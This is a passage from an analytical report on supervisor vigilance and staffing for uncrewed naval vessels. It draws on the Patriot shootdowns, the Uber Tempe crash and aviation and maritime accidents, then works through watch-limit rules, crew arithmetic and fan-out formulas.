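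Official findings support much of this argument. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It found that this approach suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley and colleagues report that the Army's board of inquiry criticised training for its "rote drills" and wrote that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", which can be consistent with the Army board's criticism because crews can meet a standard that is itself too low.

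The part about boredom is Hawley's interpretation. The Ministry of Defence does not list inattention among the factors, and the crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, challenged it and acted within a minute. In laboratory tests, the vigilance decrement makes people miss signals and raise fewer false alarms, whereas these crews acted on false alarms. Long idle periods could still have contributed, because a crew that has been waiting for hours may not have kept track of friendly aircraft and so may have nothing to check the computer's label against. This is plausible and close to what Bainbridge predicted, but the missing communications equipment would have had the same effect on an alert crew.

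Hawley's evidence also has the weakness of most expert hindsight. He admits that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be. He says crews still made similar errors in later tests, but he bases this on his own observation and gives no figures. Even so, he made his predictions about trust and training before the accidents, and two inquiries that he did not run found much the same problems.

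Hawley and colleagues warn against just adding the events of 2003 to the training syllabus, because the next surprise will be different. They want trainees to practise unfamiliar cases under a coach who explains why each decision was good or bad. They cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert. The estimate is for complex skills in general and isn't based on Patriot crews, but a course of a few weeks is short by comparison.

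After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy spent more than ten years studying how its crews made decisions. It concluded that crews needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

Closer supervision also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit could get permission, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. If a navy required a senior officer to approve every override, a supervisor with only minutes to avoid a merchant ship would face the same problem.

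### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera recorded where the car's supervisor was looking, whereas nobody recorded this for the crews in the Patriot cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

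The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and each time it changed the label, it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, to avoid braking hard for false detections, so the safety driver's alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

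The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over if needed. In the video, she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that her phone was there, streaming a television programme. She glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her final glance lasted about five seconds, and she looked up roughly a second before the car hit. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

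The safety driver looked back at the road about every eight seconds, far more often than the runner-up in the MIT experiment, but her last glance down was still too long. It lasted five seconds, which was nearly all the time she had to respond. Looking away from a display for that long would rarely matter aboard a slow vessel in open water.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also blamed much of that failure on Uber, which had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from over-trusting the automation. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. The second person had handled notes and data, but could also watch the road, and their presence discouraged the driver from watching television. Managers rarely looked at the recordings from inside the cars, which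 would have shown them what their drivers were doing.

Inattention is therefore better established here than in any of the other fatal cases. Its cause is less certain. The NTSB considered it typical of over-trust, but boredom could also make someone turn to a phone, and video can't show which it was. Cameras that warn the driver in real time have the same limit. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) tested one that compares the direction of the driver's head with the objects around the car. It can show what the driver is facing but not why she looked away.

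### An overflight and two collisions

In October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis, though nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that the pilots had been using laptops and talking about a new scheduling system, and had missed radio calls for more than an hour. The autopilot kept the aircraft level and on course, so the pilots could not feel that they had missed the point where they should have descended. Mkrtchyan and colleagues list automation among the causes of the pilots' low vigilance.

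The flight shows that a second person is not always a safeguard. Either pilot could have noticed the other's lapse, but the same conversation had distracted both. A second supervisor in a control room helps most if she has a separate duty to check the vessel at set times.

The US Navy had two fatal collisions in 2017, neither of which involved autonomy. On 17 June, the destroyer Fitzgerald failed to keep clear of a container ship crossing from its starboard side off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August, the destroyer John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The NTSB found that weak oversight by the Navy had left both crews poorly trained, and that fatigue was a problem aboard both ships.

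The second collision began when the crew transferred control of the steering without realising it. The captain had wanted one sailor to steer and another to handle the throttles, and the crew moved the steering by mistake while dividing the work between two consoles. The helmsman reported that he could no longer steer, although the rudder was working and another console had control of it. The ship collided about three minutes later. The sailors on the bridge had slept an average of about five hours in the previous 24.

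Automation should not be blamed for every lapse at a console. In these cases, tired, poorly trained people lost track of the situation on a crowded bridge, with real ships outside the window. The Navy has since adopted a fatigue policy, but even a well-rested supervisor could repeat the confusion over the steering when transferring control of a vessel between stations.

### Uncrewed boats in US trials

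Less has been published so far about accidents with uncrewed naval boats. In August 2025, Reuters described two that happened during US Navy trials that summer. In one, a BlackSea Technologies boat stopped off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a Saronic boat struck it from the side, rode over its deck and fell back into the sea. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers got him out.

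Reuters, relying partly on unnamed sources, attributed the accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another company. Procedure is an obvious concern in the towing accident, since a boat under tow should not be able to start its engine while people are close by. It is unclear whether supervision failed, because that would depend on what the people at the controls saw, how long they had and whether a command to stop would have reached the boat. An accident during a trial, with engineers standing by to deal with faults, is also weak evidence of how someone would perform alone at the end of a quiet watch.

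### The cases side by side

| Case | Warning time | Task load | Training | Staffing | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Waiting, then one urgent decision | Met the standard, but little on false alarms | Crew with poor links to headquarters | Supposed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Short, exact time not public | Sudden and high | Army board criticised it as rote | Two batteries and a command centre | Supposed |
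| Tempe, 2018 | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 0.2 from the alarm | Low | Company did little about over-trust | One person, previously two | Shown on video |
| Northwest 188, 2009 | More than an hour of missed calls | Low | Qualified airline pilots | Two pilots | Shown, and admitted by the pilots |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | About 3 minutes | High | Poor | Full bridge team, short of sleep | Confusion rather than inattention |
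| Uncrewed boats, 2025 | Not public | Trial with faults under repair | Not public | Trial teams | Not established |

Investigators showed inattention in only two of these cases, Tempe and the overflight, and the task load was low in both. In the Patriot cases, better attention might not have saved the aircraft, because the crews were looking at a display that was wrong. Shorter monitoring periods would address the first two accidents but do little about the causes of the shootdowns.

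Supervising a single vessel in open water is probably most like the airliner case in workload and most like the Tornado case in the judgement required. The supervisor will usually have more time than the Patriot crew did, but she could lose most of it through inattention, as the Northwest pilots did, and then have only a minute to decide whether to believe the label on her screen.

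## Watch limits and the number of people they require

The US and Australian navies set no maximum watch length in the documents that define their supervisors' jobs, so anyone drawing up a roster has to borrow limits from other monitoring work. Those limits cover different periods, from a single spell at a display to the working week.

| Job | Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray screeners, EU and UK | 20 minutes of images, then at least 10 without | Time on task |
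| US air traffic controllers, May 2024 | 10 hours of operational work, then 8 to 12 hours off | Shift and rest between shifts |
| British air traffic controllers, since March 2022 | Employers' own rosters, under national rules | Depends on the roster |
| Seafarers | At least 10 hours' rest in any 24, and 77 in any week | Day and week |
| US Air Force drone crews | At least 10 crews for each continuous patrol | Number of staff |
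| Remote ship operators | Breaks and enough rest, with no figures of their own | Left to the employer and general rest rules |

### Screeners and controllers

The clearest limit on time on task comes from airport security. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who examine X-ray images of cabin baggage to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. The same limit covers hold baggage and cargo, and it applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

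The clause that sets the limit cites no research. The limit fits the laboratory finding that most of the loss of attention happens within 20 to 35 minutes, but the break is only a third as long as the half-hour that restored Mackworth's participants. The rule requires a break only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a navy that copied it word for word would never have to give one to a control room supervisor on a quiet watch, who may see nothing new for an hour.

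Rules for air traffic controllers deal mainly with fatigue. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Fatigue Memo From COO to ATO Employees* (2024) lets controllers direct traffic for up to ten hours in a shift, and any work beyond that must be non-operational. Controllers must have at least eight hours off between shifts, rising to nine before a day shift and 12 after a midnight shift. The break is sensibly longest when they have to sleep by day, but eight hours off leaves little time for sleep once a controller has travelled home, eaten and travelled back.

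Britain no longer sets fixed national limits on air traffic controllers' hours. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Policy on Fatigue and Air Traffic Controllers’ Rostering System(s)* (2021) says the limits were introduced because some controllers were working excessively and some shift patterns could cause fatigue. The scheme limited duty to ten hours, according to CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for safety concerns. The CAA removed it from its requirements in March 2022. Employers must now have their own policy for managing fatigue and review their own rosters, according to the CAA's *Fatigue in air traffic management*. A quiet tower and a busy centre can therefore have different hours, but there is no longer a single British figure for a navy to copy.

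Air traffic controllers also have limits on their time at the console, though evidence of British practice is thin. In *A Question of SCRATCOH*, a thread on an aviation forum, an anonymous controller describes a local agreement at the Swanwick control centre that limits controllers to 90 minutes at the console before a half-hour break. Another contributor says that "even sitting in front of a blank screen is tiring". In South Africa, ATNS's *Guidelines to reduce fatigue in operational environment* set a minimum break of 30 minutes and say managers should plan breaks around workload, complexity and time of day.

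IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, wants controllers to work at most 32 hours a week and seven and a half hours a shift, including breaks. It cites research in which people's reactions gradually slowed when they worked 40 hours a week. That is a reason for caution about 40 hours, but it doesn't establish that 32 is the right limit, and the federation has an interest in shorter hours for its members.

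### Seafarers and remote operators

Seafarers have looser limits. The STCW convention requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 in any seven days, which allows up to 14 hours of work a day and 91 a week. The rule is meant to protect sleep, so a watchkeeper could watch one display for four hours without a pause and still comply. *MSC.1/Circ.1598*, the IMO's guidelines on fatigue, advises companies to work out the workload first and then match the number of people to it. A ship with too few people can meet the rest requirement only by leaving work undone, or appear to meet it by recording the hours wrongly.

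The IMO mostly extends these rules to shore-based operators of autonomous cargo ships. Its voluntary code refers to STCW for hours of rest and calls for enough remote operators to cover every watch and for watchkeeping duties that "maintain operational attentiveness". That phrase is about as close as any maritime rule comes to mentioning vigilance, but the code doesn't specify how long a person can stay attentive.

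British guidance for small uncrewed workboats is more practical. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703* tells employers to spread breaks through the watch, with fresh air and natural light, and to guard against "screen fatigue". Employers should also regularly assess whether operators are rested and fit for duty. But the main text doesn't specify how many minutes a spell at the screen or a break should last, so two companies could follow it and run very different watches.

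Figures for watch limits and staffing may take years to arrive. According to a draft submission published by the Council of the European Union, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed that labour and social questions about remote operators belong to the International Labour Organization, a separate United Nations agency. The IMO's own binding code could also miss its target of January 2032. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* (2026) reports that the safety committee kept that date despite a view that 2036 might be more realistic.

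### From a break rule to a crew

Giving supervisors breaks requires extra people, and simple arithmetic shows how many. Suppose a navy staffs one console round the clock in 12-hour shifts. If each person works four days in seven and loses a fifth of those days to leave and training, each supplies 4/7 × 0.8 = 0.457 shifts a day. These figures are invented, but a real roster would work the same way.

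With no break rule, the console needs two shifts a day, which requires 2 ÷ 0.457, or about 4.4, people. If each person can watch for only part of her shift, the navy divides two by that fraction to find how many shifts the console needs. With two hours on and one off, for example, she watches for two-thirds of her shift, so the console needs three shifts a day.

| Break rule | Share of shift spent watching | Shifts a day | People | Rounded up |
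|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breaks | All | 2 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 90 minutes on, 30 off | Three-quarters | 2.7 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 2 hours on, 1 off | Two-thirds | 3 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 20 minutes on, 10 off | Two-thirds | 3 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 30 minutes on, 30 off | Half | 4 | 8.8 | 9 |

The number of people needed depends on the ratio of watching time to break time, not on the length of each spell. The screeners' 20-minute spells therefore require no more staff than two-hour spells with an hour's break, though they involve six times as many handovers.

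The table slightly understates the staff needed for a control room with only one console. Two hours on and one off requires an average of one and a half people present. If the navy staggers three 12-hour shifts over the day to reach that average, somebody will still be alone, with no one to relieve them, for at least four hours at a stretch. The ratio works when three people share two consoles, or when someone on another duty can cover the breaks. Otherwise the navy needs two people present all the time, which requires a total staff of nine.

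The number of people required depends as much on weekly hours as on breaks. Four 12-hour days make a 48-hour week. With IFATCA's 32-hour week, the same console would need 6.6 people without breaks, and 9.8 with two hours on and one off. Shortening the shift from 12 hours to eight requires no extra people if weekly hours stay the same.

### Ten crews for one patrol

The US Air Force measures demand for its drones in "combat lines". GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) defines a combat line as the capability to keep an aircraft over a region almost continuously, 24 hours a day, including the flights there and back. The Air Force requires at least ten crews for each line, each with a pilot and a sensor operator, or at least 20 people.

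That is ten people for each seat, twice as many as the invented console needs without breaks and one more than it needs with half-hour spells. The Air Force worked out an ideal crew ratio in 2008, but left out some of the crews' tasks and then operated below even that ratio, according to GAO's *Air Force*. The service's own guidance warned that low ratios reduce combat capability and harm flight safety. After GAO recommended a minimum, the Air Force set it at ten crews in November 2015 and wrote it into a staffing standard in 2017. It didn't derive the figure from research on attention.

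The figure of ten crews is therefore better evidence of how many people continuous operations require than of how long people can pay attention. If one crew at a time flew the patrol in 12-hour shifts, each crew would fly one shift every five days. The rest of their working time could go to training, planning, briefings and other duties left out of a simple calculation. But a patrol may need more than one console at once, because a relief aircraft may be on its way out while another is still on station. The Predator squadron described earlier counted its crews per control station, so its shortage can't be converted directly into crews per patrol.

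Setting a minimum number of staff doesn't guarantee that the posts will be filled. In September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 Reaper pilots for 1,652 authorised posts, a shortfall of 20 per cent, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, a shortfall of 28 per cent. A naval control room that planned its staffing for half-hour spells and had the same 28 per cent shortfall would have 6.3 people per console, not quite enough for two hours on and one off.

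Closing such a gap is also slow. Reaper crews take about a year to train, and GAO found that the number of instructor posts was still based on a course of 49 training days after the course had grown to 83. Officials temporarily shortened the training to cope. A navy that introduces a watch limit before it has enough supervisors will have to break the limit, run fewer vessels or assign more vessels to each supervisor.

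### Fan-out

The third option is attractive because it requires far fewer people. The US Navy expects to have about 30 medium vessels by 2030. If each vessel had its own console, with seven supervisors per console, the Navy would need 210 people, more than two-fifths of the specialists authorised for fiscal 2027. If each console handled six vessels, 35 people would be enough.

Fan-out is the number of platforms that one person can supervise at once. In an early attempt to calculate it, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, argued that it rises when robots can work alone for longer and need less time from the person each time. The usual formula is:

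fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a platform can run by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to bring that performance back up. While one platform runs alone, she can attend to others, and the number she can fit in is neglect time divided by interaction time. The total she can supervise is that number plus 1, for the platform she started with.

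If a vessel can run for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives 30 ÷ 1 + 1 = 31 vessels per supervisor. Each vessel would keep her busy for one minute in every 31, or about 3 per cent of the time, so all 31 would keep her busy constantly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people did much worse when they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time, which would limit her to 21 vessels.

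### The correction for waiting

Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that the formula assumes the supervisor attends to each platform the moment it needs her. In practice it may have to wait because she is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They added both kinds of waiting to the time each platform takes up:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

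If each vessel in the example waits two minutes on average for the supervisor to respond, the answer falls from 31 to 30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11, even though the vessels and the supervisor's working speed are the same.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on missions to attack air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software gave each group of three people a different amount of help. For one group, it armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

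When the researchers included waiting, the predicted number of aircraft in the busier session fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software, with the smallest fall for the most automated version. Failing to notice a problem caused most of the waiting in both sessions, and far more than queues did.

One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected aircraft that needed attention. Hart's participants also made work for themselves, but they had almost nothing else to do. With this software, the extra work took attention from real problems, so a planning aid that keeps a supervisor occupied on a quiet watch could distract her on a busy one.

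The percentages are rough. Only three people used each version, the simulation ran several times faster than real time, and most participants had no more than two hours' training. The researchers also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing, even if the person had seen the problem and was still thinking. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a person can manage well.

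### What the formula ignores

The original formula treats the 97 per cent of the time when a supervisor has nothing to do as spare capacity, even though she may be daydreaming. The corrected formula includes the delay when she fails to notice something, and Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that boredom as well as overwork can cause such lapses. But it uses one average delay, so it can't show that she responds faster in her first ten minutes than in her third hour.

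The average delay also depends on how many platforms the supervisor has. A delay measured with four aircraft won't stay the same with 11, because the queues will be longer and she will look at each aircraft less often. A navy would have to measure the delay with the number of platforms it planned to use.

Emergencies are a bigger problem for the formula, because it assumes platforms need help independently of one another. In the quiet watch, the supervisor spent five minutes checking one vessel after its data link returned. If 11 vessels had lost a shared satellite channel, she would have started checking the last one 50 minutes after the channel came back. The last vessel would have waited 25 minutes in a group of six and ten minutes in a group of three.

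Whether that matters depends on what a vessel can safely do while it waits. In open water it may be able to stop or keep circling. In a shipping lane, if each vessel had 12 minutes before meeting a merchant ship, she would finish checking only two in time and would have started on a third.

The IMO's code for cargo ships partly addresses this. Under the code, consoles that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and let the supervisor pass some ships to another console. Abnormal situations that affect more than one ship should count as alarms. These features are sensible, but passing a ship to another console helps only if a supervisor is on watch there.

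More platforms would give an underloaded supervisor more to do. With 11 of the vessels in the example, she would be busy for about a third of the time. That may suit her attention better than being busy for only 3 per cent of it, though the evidence that a moderate load helps is unsettled. But the same 11 vessels would overwhelm her when the satellite channel failed, so no single number is right for both routine operation and an emergency.

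The navy should base the number of vessels per supervisor on the most demanding hour, because there are other remedies for boredom but not for overload. In busy waters, that might mean two or three vessels. The supervisor would then be idle about nine-tenths of the time, so the navy would still need a way to keep her attentive.

### Rotation between duties

Short watches are one way to limit loss of attention, but each change of supervisor carries a risk. The study of air traffic controllers described earlier found that errors were most common in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over.

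| Length of each spell | Handovers a day | Time within 15 minutes of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 72 | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 50% |
| 90 minutes | 16 | 17% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 13% |

This may exaggerate the danger of short spells, because two people who swap every half-hour will remember much of the situation from their last spell, whereas someone arriving from home has to learn it afresh. But if each handover takes five minutes, half-hour spells would still take up four hours of two people's time every day, compared with one hour for two-hour spells.

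Rotation makes better use of the time away from the display. The screeners' rule only requires them to stop looking at images, so they can do other work in those ten minutes. A supervisor could alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of planning the next mission or checking maintenance records. The console would still need 8.8 people, but about half of their working time would go to work that had to be done anyway.

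A supervisor who rotates between the console and another job must be able to leave that job on time. Planning a route can usually wait, but a half-finished repair often can't. This is a problem for the US Navy's specialists, who do both. Rotation also does little to reduce fatigue. CHIRP noted that compulsory work away from the console counted towards the old ten-hour limit for British air traffic controllers, and a navy should count it the same way.

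### Pairs

Keeping two supervisors on duty together requires four shifts a day, or 8.8 people. That is the same number as half-hour spells require, but the navy gets a second person watching and far fewer handovers. If it staggers the shifts, so that one supervisor changes at 08:00 and 20:00 and the other at 02:00 and 14:00, someone who already knows the situation is present at every handover.

The second person needs a specific task. Uber removed a potential check on its test drivers when it took the second employee out of the cars, but the two pilots who overflew Minneapolis were distracted together. One supervisor might watch the traffic while the other checks the age of the data and the vessel's position every 15 minutes. If both watch the same display, neither gets a break and each may assume the other has seen the problem.

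A pair can also divide the work when several vessels need help at once. If six vessels each needed five minutes of help, the last would wait ten minutes with two people on watch, instead of 25 with one.

### On-call relief

Several consoles can share a relief supervisor who comes when needed, which takes fewer people than putting a pair at each console, but her time on call still has to be staffed. In its guidance for controllers, Britain's CAA counts time on call as part of the duty period. On that basis, one relief for one console would add two shifts a day and bring the total to 8.8 people, the same as a pair. One relief shared by four consoles would bring the total for all four to 22 people, or 5.5 per console.

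If the relief also covers routine breaks, she can give each of the four supervisors half an hour off after every two hours on watch. This takes far fewer people than half-hour spells, which would require 35 for the four consoles. However, she is then usually covering a break when a vessel needs help, so the supervisor on that break has to come back.

A relief operator who comes only in emergencies does nothing to keep the others attentive during the quiet hours. They must notice the problem before they can call her, and she arrives not knowing what has been happening. If she takes three minutes to reach the console and five to understand the traffic, she has four minutes left in an encounter that allows 12. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency requires the master of a remotely operated vessel to be physically present at an operations centre and readily available to take control. A naval relief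 would have to be at least as close. If a failed satellite channel sets off alarms at all four consoles, she can go to only one.
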